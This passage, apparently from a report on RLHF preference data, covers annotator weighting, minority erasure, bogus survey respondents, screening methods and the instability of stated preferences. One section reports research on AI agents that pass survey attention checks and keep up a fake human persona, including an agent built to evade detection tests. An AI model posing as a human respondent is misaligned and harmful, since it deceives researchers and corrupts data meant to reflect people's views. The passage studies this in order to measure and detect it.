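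Eckman and colleagues tested this on 3,000 tweets with simulated annotators, making type B more likely than type A to call a tweet offensive. They trained a classifier on a balanced dataset, on two datasets with too few type B annotations, and on a dataset corrected by copying type B annotations. They compared the model's predicted probability that a tweet was offensive with the share of annotators who had called it offensive. The unbalanced datasets made these probabilities less accurate, and the error grew with the difference between the two types. The corrected dataset did about as well as the balanced one. A standard measure of yes-or-no accuracy hardly differed between datasets, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the problem. Reward models are vulnerable to the same problem because the gaps between their scores depend on the share of people who chose each response.

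Results for hate speech were unstable, and copying didn't clearly help, probably because few tweets had been labelled as hate speech. Copying worked better on tweets that the annotators disagreed about. Weighting assumes that the annotators in a group are typical of that group, and the simulation made this true of type B annotators by design. The study therefore shows that the correction can carry over to a model when the assumption holds, but it doesn't test whether the assumption holds for real annotators.

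### One score for everyone

Even perfect weights don't ensure that the resulting model serves the whole population. Suppose 70% of adults want a practical reply when they tell a chatbot about a bad day, and 30% want a comforting one. A perfectly weighted dataset reproduces these shares, and the reward model then learns to score the practical reply higher by ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains what training ideally does with such a gap. The final probability of a reply is proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where r is its score and β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the language model originally gave each reply half the time.

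| β | Practical replies | Comforting replies |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 0.02% |

The setting in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* corresponds to a β of 10, although real training may stop short of this ideal. At that value, a group that makes up 30% of both the population and the weighted data would get the reply it wants about once in 5,000 times. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this kind of loss "minority erasure". A β of 1 doesn't solve the problem either. The model then gives each type of reply in the right proportion but to users at random, so people who want comfort still get a practical reply 70% of the time.

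Many developers lose the minority's view even earlier by keeping only the majority's choice for each pair of responses. A 70–30 split and a 99–1 split then give the reward model the same label, however carefully the developers weighted the annotators.

With three or more responses, pooling can also go against the majority. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by how often each one beats a randomly chosen alternative, which is equivalent to the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins seven pairwise choices, blue six and green two, so red gets the highest score even though three people like blue best. Without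 green, blue would beat red by three to two. The ranking therefore depends on which responses the developers included, and weighting the annotators can't remove that dependence.

The Borda count tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. That may suit a chatbot that has to give everyone the same answer, but people can accept that the data is representative and still object to this choice about how to settle disagreements.

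Some researchers have changed how the scores are pooled. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy showed that reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can make the ranking follow majority votes when those votes are consistent with each other. This would put blue first in the colour example, but it wouldn't help the 30% who want comfort. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) cites a proof that no single reward can serve diverse groups equitably. It also cites a proposal to learn several rewards and train the model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst.

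Separate reward models require enough annotators from each group. In the pool of 1,000, a reward model for people over 65 would learn from the same 50 people. A weight of 4.4 makes no difference, because all 50 have the same weight. If they are unusually keen on technology, the model will learn the preferences of older people who are keen on technology and apply them to everyone over 65.

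## Inattentive, fraudulent and automated respondents

Quotas and weights rely on what annotators report about themselves, and some of those reports are false. Kennedy explained in *Exploring the Assumption That Online Opt-in Respondents Are Answering in Good Faith* why this problem differs from self-selection. If sincere volunteers differ from the population, a better statistical model may correct for the difference, but if someone invents an age and clicks at random, weighting only changes how much the invented answers count.

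### Careless people, impostors and machines

Some bad data comes from people who are honest about who they are but rush, tire or skip the instructions. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes the researcher Justin Sulik, who expects 5% to 10% of online data to be junk, depending on the platform. Sulik says attention slips even when people try hard, so one failed check doesn't make the rest of someone's answers worthless.

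Impostors lie about who they are, usually to qualify for paid studies. Leib Litman, a cofounder of the survey company CloudResearch, studied Mechanical Turk workers who had a record of giving poor data. His team showed them pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, and 96% gave the Indian name. The team then invited suspicious respondents to video interviews and spoke with people who were outside the United States, some of whom knew little English. Other researchers had assumed such accounts were bots.

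One person may also run several accounts. Litman found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker accounts. If 50 people each hold five of the 1,000 accounts in a pool and everyone else holds one, the pool contains only 800 people, and the preferences of those 50 are counted five times.

With AI, a participant can also paste in a chatbot's answers or hand the whole study to an agent, a program that operates a web browser by itself. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) treats these as two ends of a continuum. Someone who uses a chatbot to translate a question is near the harmless end.

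Pew's term "bogus respondent" partly overlaps with these groups. It includes most impostors, who only want the reward, but not sincere people who lose concentration.

### Why the errors don't cancel out

Random answers average out only when the truth is close to an even split. Suppose 2% of adults have some trait and 5% of a sample answers by tossing a coin. The survey's estimate will be 4.4%, more than twice the true figure. If the same 5% always answer yes, the estimate will be 6.9%.

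Bogus respondents tend to say yes, perhaps because a yes often qualifies them for a longer, better-paid survey. Kennedy showed that in Pew's 2021 comparison of six samples, 29% of Hispanic respondents in the opt-in samples said they had served in the military, compared with 9% in the randomly recruited panels. The true share was 4%. Not every error has this cause, though. Only 33% of adults had a retirement savings account, but the estimate was 46% in the opt-in samples and 51% in the randomly recruited panels.

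Bogus respondents also pick options near the top of a list. They may claim to be young or Hispanic because people in these groups are in demand and qualify for more surveys. The format of the questions may also contribute. Surveys often ask about Hispanic ethnicity with a yes-or-no question, so respondents who always say yes are counted as Hispanic. In Pew's latest study, the menu of birth years started at 2006, so anyone who chose the top option was recorded as 18.

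Quotas can make this worse. A recruiter who is short of young Hispanic annotators keeps those places open longest, which gives impostors more time to fill them.

### Pew's test of three screens

Researchers usually try to remove bogus respondents before analysing their data. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tested three ways of doing this on an opt-in survey of 11,114 American adults. The survey had no demographic quotas and was conducted in November 2024, shortly after the presidential election.

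The first screen was a set of four trap questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Of all respondents, 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that Pew had made up, and 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from a government agency that closed in 1920. Another 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, and 8% said they had served on a rare class of icebreaker. These groups overlapped, and Pew flagged the 1,963 people (18%) who said yes to at least one question.

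The second was Sentry, a commercial system from CloudResearch that questions people before a survey begins and checks their device and location. It normally turns away those who fail, but Pew let everyone through and recorded the results. Nearly half, 5,369 people, failed at least one check, most often because of a poor written answer.

For the third screen, Pew asked respondents for their name and address and looked for them in a commercial database of registered voters. Only 49% agreed to give these details, and Pew found 73% of those people in the database. The screen kept 3,977 people and removed 64% of the sample.

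Nobody knows which respondents were bogus, so Mercer compared data quality before and after each screen, reweighting the remaining respondents each time. The order effect in the table is the change in an option's share when it moves to the top of the list, averaged over 13 questions.

| Measure | No screen | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter file |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Respondents kept | 11,114 | 9,151 | 5,745 | 3,977 |
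| Said yes to 10 or more of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| – aged 18–29 | 10% | 2% at most | 4% | 25% |
| – Hispanic | 13% | 2% at most | 3% | 18% |
| Gave a problematic written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
| Average order effect | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| – aged 18–29 | 11 points | 4 points | 6 points | 15 points |
| – Hispanic | 12 points | 5 points | 6 points | 16 points |
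| Reported presidential vote | tie | Harris +3 | Harris +6 | Harris +7 |

Trap questions and prescreening improved the data by similar amounts, but prescreening removed about 3,400 more people, some of whom were probably sincere. The yes-saying figures slightly overstate the benefit of both methods, because trap questions remove people for saying yes and Sentry tests for the same habit. Order effects are a more independent test, and they roughly halved under either method.

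Matching respondents to the voter file made the data worse. Among people who agreed to give their name and address, 12% said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 3% of those who refused. The half of the sample that agreed therefore contained about four fifths of the people who said yes that often. Most people who refused were apparently genuine respondents who valued their privacy, while many bogus respondents were willing to supply a name and address.

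The matching step should then have caught them, but heavy yes-sayers made up 12% both of the people who gave their details and of those Pew found in the voter file. Mercer concludes that a fair number of bogus respondents gave details that matched a real voter, possibly someone else. Pollsters may still want the file for its record of who voted in past elections.

### When two errors offset each other

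Without screening, the survey estimated that Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were tied at 48%, close to the actual result of 50% to 48%. Every screen moved the estimate further from that result, which looks like an argument against screening.

Mercer attributes the accuracy of the unscreened figure to luck, because two errors offset each other. Selection bias made sincere respondents lean too far towards Harris, while bogus respondents leaned towards Trump. Among people who gave problematic written answers, Trump led by 29 points. Bogus respondents don't seem to favour one party consistently, and may just name whoever won. In Pew's 2021 samples, people who said yes to nearly everything claimed to have voted for Joe Biden, by margins of 34 to 51 points.

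Trap questions or prescreening also made estimated turnout among registered voters less accurate, raising it from 84% to 87% when the true figure was about 77%. The option for having voted came last, so people who pick early options had been lowering the estimate, which partly offset sincere respondents' tendency to overstate turnout.

The same could happen to a developer. If the enthusiasts in an annotator pool prefer long responses and the careless annotators click at random, removing the careless ones may move the estimate away from the public's view. Screening would still be worthwhile, because the remaining error is selection bias, which the developer may be able to measure and correct. Without screening, the estimate is right only while the two errors happen to offset each other.

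### Who is left after screening

Screens remove a larger share of some groups than others. Trap questions flagged Hispanic respondents 22 percentage points more often than non-Hispanic white respondents, and prescreening flagged them 19 points more often. Both also flagged men and people aged 18 to 29 at higher rates. Mercer warns against concluding that young or Hispanic people are poor respondents, since many of those flagged had probably lied about their age or ethnicity.

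Removing these respondents changes the survey's results for young and Hispanic voters. Among voters under 30, Trump's two-point lead became a Harris lead of three points with trap questions and six with prescreening. Among Hispanic voters, Harris's lead went from nine points to eight with trap questions, but to 16 with prescreening. The choice of screen affected the results for these two groups more than those for the whole sample.

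Screening can also increase the weights of the people who remain. Suppose 150 of 1,000 annotators say they are Hispanic, in a country where the true share is 18%. Each gets a weight of 1.2. A screen then removes 60 of them and 85 of the others, so 90 of the remaining 855 are Hispanic and their weight rises to 1.71. If the 60 were impostors, the new estimate uses fewer but better answers. If many were real people who read quickly or found a question confusing, the developer has given more weight to unusually patient Hispanic annotators.

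The link between education and being flagged depended on the method. Prescreening flagged people with no more than a high school education 13 percentage points more often than graduates, while trap questions flagged graduates slightly more often than either of the less educated groups. Annotator pools already have too many graduates, so a screen that behaved like Sentry could add to that imbalance. A developer who keeps a record of the people removed can detect this by comparing the pool's makeup before and after screening.

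Mercer notes that the simpler approach of removing people who finish too fast or choose the same option throughout misses most bogus respondents. Many attention checks, which test whether someone is reading the questions, also miss them, and some genuine respondents fail these checks.

### The dispute over AI agents

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, the political scientist Sean Westwood (2025) showed that an AI agent could get past these checks as well. The agent passed standard attention checks in 99.8% of 6,000 trials. It also kept up a consistent persona and gave plausible answers to questions about its finances and family. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a human.

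In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood showed a possible threat but didn't measure actual contamination. They accept that an agent can complete a survey when a person gives it the link, but argue that Westwood didn't show that agents can open accounts on a research platform, build up a credible history there and take part repeatedly without being noticed. They also criticise Westwood for withholding the agent's code, which prevents others from checking the results. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. They released the reply themselves after the journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected it.

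Prolific then funded *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study of 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It found signs of agents in 11% to 16% of responses from Mechanical Turk and in no more than 1% from any other platform. The flagged responses were low quality, more like those of old-fashioned scripted bots than of modern AI.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes the study's main weakness. Prolific had a financial stake in the result and supplied the detection tool, which outside researchers can't examine. Westwood turned down an invitation to work on the study. In a trial run, the tool had correctly sorted 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people, but all the AI surveys came from five known systems, one of them Prolific's own.

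*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) found higher rates in October 2026. The researchers, who work at universities and have no declared link to Prolific, first gave their tests to 211 people in person to learn how often humans fail them. They then surveyed members of seven platforms.

| Source of respondents | People | Failed at least one of five AI tests |
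|---|---:|---:|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 100 | 41.0% |

The rate for Prolific was not significantly different from the rate for people tested in person, so the two studies agree that agents were rare on Prolific. They also agree that Mechanical Turk was by far the worst platform. They differ most on the platforms in between, perhaps because the university team's tests can also catch people who look up answers or paste in text. For that reason, the 20% for the Qualtrics panel is not a measure of agents alone. The tests would also miss any agent that passed all of them, which would make the true figures higher.

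Zhang, Walatka and colleagues think such agents are unlikely to be common yet, because the one that avoided detection was built by an expert who knew all the tests, and it cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. This reasoning is weaker for preference data, which can pay more. At $90 an hour, the top rate for the Community Alignment dataset, the roughly eight minutes a person took to finish the survey would earn $12, more than the agent cost to run. Running costs may also fall. But an annotator whom a labelling company has hired and spoken to by video is harder to impersonate than an anonymous member of a survey site.

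Prolific's study found that differences between human respondents on different kinds of platform mattered several times more than agents or AI help. Platforms that recruit and manage their own members did best, and marketplaces that resell access to other companies' panels did worst. Prolific funded the study and is a platform of the first kind, so the finding favors its business, but Litman and Sulik also consider careless and dishonest people a bigger problem than agents or AI help. Westwood agrees that people who rush through surveys for the money are probably still the most common source of fraud.

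### People who borrow a chatbot's answer

More people use AI for part of a study than for all of it. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 Prolific members, in which about two thirds said they had never used AI to help with open-ended questions. About a quarter said they sometimes did, and fewer than 10% said they did so very often. The researchers had promised that nobody would lose future work by admitting it, but some people may still have hidden their AI use.

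Estimates of AI use vary across studies that observe participants' behavior. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* recorded the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025. About 9% submitted answers that they could not have typed themselves, despite measures to deter this. Rilla and colleagues found in a pilot study that 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open question, though copying a question doesn't prove that someone gave it to a chatbot. They also cite an experiment in which up to 24% of crowd workers used AI after researchers had asked them not to.

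These figures mostly concern written answers, so they are an uncertain guide to how often annotators ask a chatbot which of two responses is better. Annotators have a reason to do so, because comparing two long responses takes effort and a chatbot can do it in seconds. A click also leaves less evidence of chatbot use than a written answer does.

Annotators who copy a chatbot's choices bias preference data towards the responses that chatbot favours. Suppose the public splits evenly between responses A and B, but 100 of 1,000 annotators copy the same chatbot, which chooses A. If the other 900 split evenly, A wins 55% of the choices, because the chatbot's one choice is counted 100 times. A model trained on this data would learn partly from the chatbot's choices, even though the data is labelled as human preferences.

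Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found an effect of this kind when they asked, at the end of their survey, how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Responses that had failed the AI tests averaged 2.47, compared with 1.04 for the rest. Mechanical Turk respondents seemed far more tolerant of the practice than people questioned in person, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers removed the flagged responses. Surveys of opinions about AI may be especially prone to this error, because the people most comfortable with AI are the most likely to let it answer for them.

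### What careless clicks do to a measured preference

Older models of carelessness are easier to work with. Suppose 45% of careful choices favour response A over response B, so B is the more popular. One choice in five is careless, and the annotator just picks whichever response comes first. If p is A's share of the careful choices, b the share of careless choices and f the share of comparisons that show A first, then A's measured share is

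(1 − b)p + bf.

If the developer always shows A first, A gets 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 = 56% of the choices and appears more popular. If A always comes second, it gets 36%. A reward model trained on the first dataset would learn a score gap of 0.24 in favour of A, whereas careful annotators' choices would have produced a gap of 0.20 in favour of B.

Showing the responses in random order makes f equal to one half, which gives A 46%. The developer now has the right winner, but the margin is too small. Random order also lets the developer estimate the share of careless choices, which equals the 20-point difference between A's share when it comes first (56%) and when it comes second (36%). This estimate is correct only if careless annotators all favour the first position, because people who click at random don't add to the difference.

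Careless choices can distort comparisons between groups even when the order of responses is randomized. Suppose 80% of both younger and older adults prefer response A, but 30% of the younger annotators' choices are careless and only 5% of the older ones' are. The data will show 71% support among the young and 78.5% among the old, a gap of 7.5 points even though the two groups have the same preferences. Pew's results give some reason to expect this pattern, because the average order effect was 11 points for respondents under 30 and 3 points for those aged 65 and over.

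### Checking people who are allowed to disagree

A developer can't identify careless annotators by their unusual preferences alone, because an unusual preference may be sincere. Most survey researchers avoid this difficulty because their trap questions have true answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works out how much the difficulty matters, using a model in which an annotator judges a comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. The developer wants to estimate η.

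Inattentive annotators can be detected by having an expert judge some of the same comparisons and counting how often the two agree, but this takes many more comparisons when careful people often disagree. Suppose 60% of careful people would choose response A, and the expert also has a 60% chance of choosing it. A careful annotator then agrees with the expert 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while someone who tosses a coin agrees 50% of the time. Telling them apart would take thousands of such comparisons. If careful people and the expert each had a 90% chance of choosing A, the careful annotator would agree 82% of the time, and a few dozen comparisons would be enough.

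Real datasets contain many close calls. On three of the four datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, even an ideal test needed between 100 and 500 comparisons per annotator to be reasonably reliable. If an annotator produces 1,000 comparisons a week, an expert would have to redo a large part of that week's work.

Their alternative is to show annotators some comparisons twice and see whether they choose the same response. This compares people with themselves, so those with unusual tastes can pass. Let δ (delta) be the chance that a careful annotator has no settled view the second time and picks at random. The expected rate of agreement is

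1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

With δ at 0.1, a fully careful annotator agrees with their earlier choice 95% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of comparisons does so 86% of the time. However, annotators can be consistent without being careful. Someone who always picks the first response is perfectly consistent unless the developer swaps the order, and someone who asks a chatbot may be consistent even then. A developer could also mistake a sincere change of mind for carelessness.

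### Golden questions and bonuses

Another approach is to mix in golden questions, which are comparisons with a known answer that look like all the others. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of them on 90 Prolific members. Each person chose the safer of two responses in nine comparisons, two of which were golden questions. Anyone who got both of those right earned a bonus worth half the basic pay.

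For 45 of the annotators, the checks were two golden questions, comparisons in which a reward model assigned one response a probability above 99.99% of being the better one. The other 45 saw the same comparisons with an added instruction to select a particular response, as in a typical survey attention check. The researchers then looked at the seven remaining comparisons, which also had fairly clear answers.

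| Type of check | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The golden questions separated good annotators from bad ones somewhat better than the explicit instruction did, probably because annotators can easily spot and obey an instruction without reading the rest. With 45 people per group and seven comparisons each, the four-point difference between the gaps could be chance. Even those who failed were right more than 80% of the time, so excluding them would discard mostly good data.

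The bonus is meant to encourage care, but annotators can respond by doing just enough to pass. Liu, Wang and colleagues analysed this as a contract between a company that can't see effort and an annotator who would rather avoid it. Under an all-or-nothing bonus, the company's loss from not seeing effort shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. If pay instead rises steadily with the score, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Going from 100 checks to 400 would then divide the loss by about 2.3 with the bonus and by 4 with pay that rises with the score. These results come from a model of rational annotators and hold only for large numbers of checks, so they are better evidence for the direction of the advantage than for its size.

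Golden questions also carry a risk for population claims. In the experiment, the answer key came from a reward model trained on earlier annotators' choices. This does little harm when one response is plainly dangerous, but on a question of taste the key records what most earlier annotators liked, and people who sincerely disagree will fail.

Suppose a developer keeps only annotators who match the key on two golden questions. In one group, 2% of people sincerely prefer the other response on each question, and in a second group 10% do. If their views on the two questions are unrelated, the check removes 4% of the first group and 19% of the second, even if everyone reads carefully. A quota can restore the second group's numbers, but the replacements will be members who agree with the key. A bonus for matching the key has a similar effect without removing anyone, because it pays people to guess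 which response the developer wants. Developers can reduce both problems by using golden questions in which one response is factually wrong or ignores the prompt, rather than questions of taste.

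## Whether recorded choices reflect what people prefer

A developer could draw a perfect random sample of a country's adults, get honest, careful answers from everyone in it, and still misreport what the country prefers. Some people have no preference to report, some form one as they answer, and some understand the question differently than others do. The response a person would have liked best may also not be among the options shown. These are measurement errors, so better sampling doesn't reduce them.

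### Answers without an opinion

Survey researchers learned how common the first problem is by asking the same people the same questions again. Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) used a study that questioned American adults several times over four years. On a typical policy question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side two years later. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, about 10 in 20 would have.

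People's answers from two years earlier and from four years earlier predicted their latest answers equally well. If opinions had drifted gradually, the more recent answers would have been the better predictor, so changes of mind couldn't explain why people's answers varied. Converse concluded that part of the public had fixed opinions and nearly everyone else answered at random. This model almost perfectly fitted a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity, but it fitted the other questions less well. The random answers became known as non-attitudes.

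Under this model, if a share s of people have fixed opinions, then s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.65, which gives s = 30%. If 80% of people with fixed opinions favour a policy, a survey of the whole population would show 59% in favour (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5), although only 24% favour it, 6% oppose it and 70% have no view.

Converse argued against blaming unstable answers on badly written questions. People who had brought up an issue themselves gave much more stable answers to the same questions, so he concluded that the wording worked for people who cared about the issue.

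Preferences between chatbot responses can change within days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Ten of them came back three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called it "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, and because a switch to "about the same" counted as a change, 50% isn't exactly the rate expected by chance.

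Forcing people to choose hides how many have no preference. When annotators in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) could mark two answers as equally good, they did so in 39 of 96 comparisons. Suppose 36% of a public prefers response A, 24% prefers B and 40% has no preference. If those with no preference choose at random, A gets 56% of forced choices. If the developer offers a tie option and then discards the ties, A gets 60% of the remaining choices. Both figures look like majority support, though only 36% of the public prefers A.

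### Preferences formed while answering

People can also form a real preference on the spot, and it then depends on how someone asks. The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), describes an experiment in a Las Vegas casino with two bets:

- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24
- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5

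The safer bet and the riskier bet were both worth nine chips on average, and participants chose them about equally often. But when asked the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic explains that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the odds. Economists tried to remove the effect with higher stakes and stricter controls, and mostly failed. However, it disappeared in markets where people faced the bets repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency.

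Preference data also includes both scores and choices. PRISM asked people to score each response, while Community Alignment asked them to pick one of four. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes testing whether the form matters by collecting both scores and direct choices for the same pairs of responses and counting how often they agree.

People may apply different standards on different occasions, even when they use the same form. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues found a PRISM participant who scored the same neutral reply to "Do you think Kanye is a good role model?" at 87 and at 54. The participant may have seen the reply as balanced when giving the higher score and as evasive when giving the lower one.

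Annotators may not be very attached to their choices either. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 50 Prolific members compared AI responses, and researchers secretly swapped each person's chosen response for the rejected one four times. Thirty-nine people reported none of the swaps, though some may have noticed and said nothing. The others could still have preferred their original choice when they made it, so the experiment is better evidence that preferences are weakly held than that the recorded choices were wrong.

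### One word, several questions

Annotators with firm preferences may still interpret the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical.

Suppose everyone in a country agrees that response A is more informative and response B is more comforting. When asked which is more helpful, 80% of younger adults take "helpful" to mean informative, but only 30% of older adults do. A then gets 80% of the choices from younger adults and 30% from older adults. A developer may conclude that the two groups want different chatbots, even though they might have agreed if asked which response they would rather receive.

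Anthropic let its workers decide what "helpful" meant, which left room for their own values but also for this kind of confusion. Detailed instructions reduce the confusion by imposing the developer's definition, but the choices are then weaker evidence of what annotators would want for themselves.

### How often annotators contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that before developers work out how to combine annotators' answers, they should check whether those answers are preferences at all. They looked for contradictions in two datasets and counted a gap of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale as inconsistent.

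One analysis of PRISM found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had scored very similar material, and 136 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. But the prompt and response were both the same in only 65 of the 136, and only 44 of those also came from the same model. Where the responses differed, different scores may be justified. A broader count in the analysis's appendix found inconsistency in 55% of about 44,000 pairs, but this probably includes many pairs of different answers to a single question, since PRISM's participants rated up to four answers at a time.

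The researchers sorted the 44 strictest cases by hand, classing 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, four as errors such as not reading the response, and one as a real but unsettled view. One person had scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Eighteen of the 44 cases involved greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, and only four involved contested values, so the cases are weak evidence about the value judgements that most concern Ghafouri and colleagues.

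The other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), tests value judgements more directly. In it, 100 Prolific members rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent apart from wording.

| Subject of the pair | Average ratings | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
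|---|---:|---:|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

For the app prompts, individual swings nearly cancelled out, so the wording hardly affected the average. For the reactor prompts, they didn't cancel, and a larger sample would have shown the same 15-point gap. But a single researcher judged which prompts were equivalent. One reactor prompt mentioned ignoring alarms and the other mentioned maximising power output, and a careful reader could find the first more worrying.

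### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points. For this result, they used a different measure of inconsistency. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, and divided this by the variation in random groups of that person's ratings.

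This measure doesn't use repeated questions, and it can penalise careful people. Suppose two themes each contain three mild and three severe requests. Anna rates every request in one theme 90 and every request in the other 30. Her ratings don't vary within themes, so she scores zero, which counts as perfectly consistent. Ben rates every mild request 10 and every severe one 90. His ratings vary about as much within themes as overall, so he scores about 1, the same as someone answering at random, even though he might give identical ratings if asked again next week.

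The headline figures also overstate the effect of removing people. The 13 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points. The researchers also simulated many panels of five people to compare verdicts. Panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11 prompts. The 18.6% appears to come from adding the two counts, although only the first results from removing inconsistent annotators. Verdicts were also unusually likely to change because Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen many borderline prompts.

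An 11% change in verdicts is substantial, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. The annotators with high inconsistency scores rated prompts as less harmful on average, so removing them makes the remaining pool stricter. If some of them sincerely hold a more permissive view, the filter has introduced selection bias. Age, gender, politics and other traits barely predicted who was inconsistent. A filtered pool could therefore match the census as closely as before, and demographic weights wouldn't restore the missing views.

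Real ambivalence can also look like carelessness or the lack of a view. Response A gets 75% of the choices in each of the following three populations.

| Population | Two different people agree | One person agrees with their earlier choice |
|---|---:|---:|
| 75% always choose A and 25% always choose B | 62.5% | 100% |
| Half always choose A and half toss a coin | 62.5% | 75% |
| Everyone leans towards A and chooses it three times in four | 62.5% | 62.5% |

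Developers often report agreement between annotators, but it can't be used to distinguish these populations. Repeating questions can distinguish them, but the people in the last row contradict themselves most often, even though they all have a real, if mild, preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that developers can reasonably train on such mild preferences. They also say that nobody has yet shown whether filtering by their measures produces better reward models.

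Giving unreliable annotators less weight is less drastic than removing them. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) jointly estimates each annotator's reliability and the true answer to each comparison, so that annotators aren't penalized for being assigned hard comparisons. But the method assumes that each comparison has a true answer, so on matters of taste it has the same weakness as golden questions.

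### Candidate responses as answer options

People answering a survey with fixed answers can only pick from the options listed. Annotators who provide preference data are similarly limited to the candidate responses, which a language model usually writes. Zhang and colleagues used the YouGov survey from Meta's Community Alignment project to test how much this restricts what annotators can express.

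The study focused on two broad differences in values from international surveys. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. For each of 60 everyday prompts, respondents chose among four responses: two at opposite ends of a scale, a balanced one, and a default response from Meta's Llama model. The researchers scored each person by averaging their choices, excluding any default responses. They then had 21 models answer the same prompts and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate where the answers fell.

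In English, the models' answers clustered at the secular and self-expression ends of the two scales, and the researchers report that they matched only 41% of people's preferences. That figure is the share of people whose score on each scale was at least as high as the lowest score any model got on it. It doesn't mean that people would reject 59% of the models' answers.

Some of the spread in people's scores may also be noise. About 70% of the prompts concerned these two scales, so a respondent's 20 prompts would include about seven per scale if the two had equal shares. Someone who picked at random among the three written responses would have an expected score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.15 over seven prompts. Random choosers would therefore score on both sides of the balanced position, and some would count among the unmatched 59%.

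Researchers can measure the shortage of options from the models' responses alone, without measuring people's values. When the models wrote four responses to a prompt in the usual way, on average 15% of the sets included a traditional response and 30% included a survival-oriented one. When the researchers asked a model for four responses that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. If each ordinary response had the same independent chance of being traditional, a developer would have to show about 23 of them to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one.

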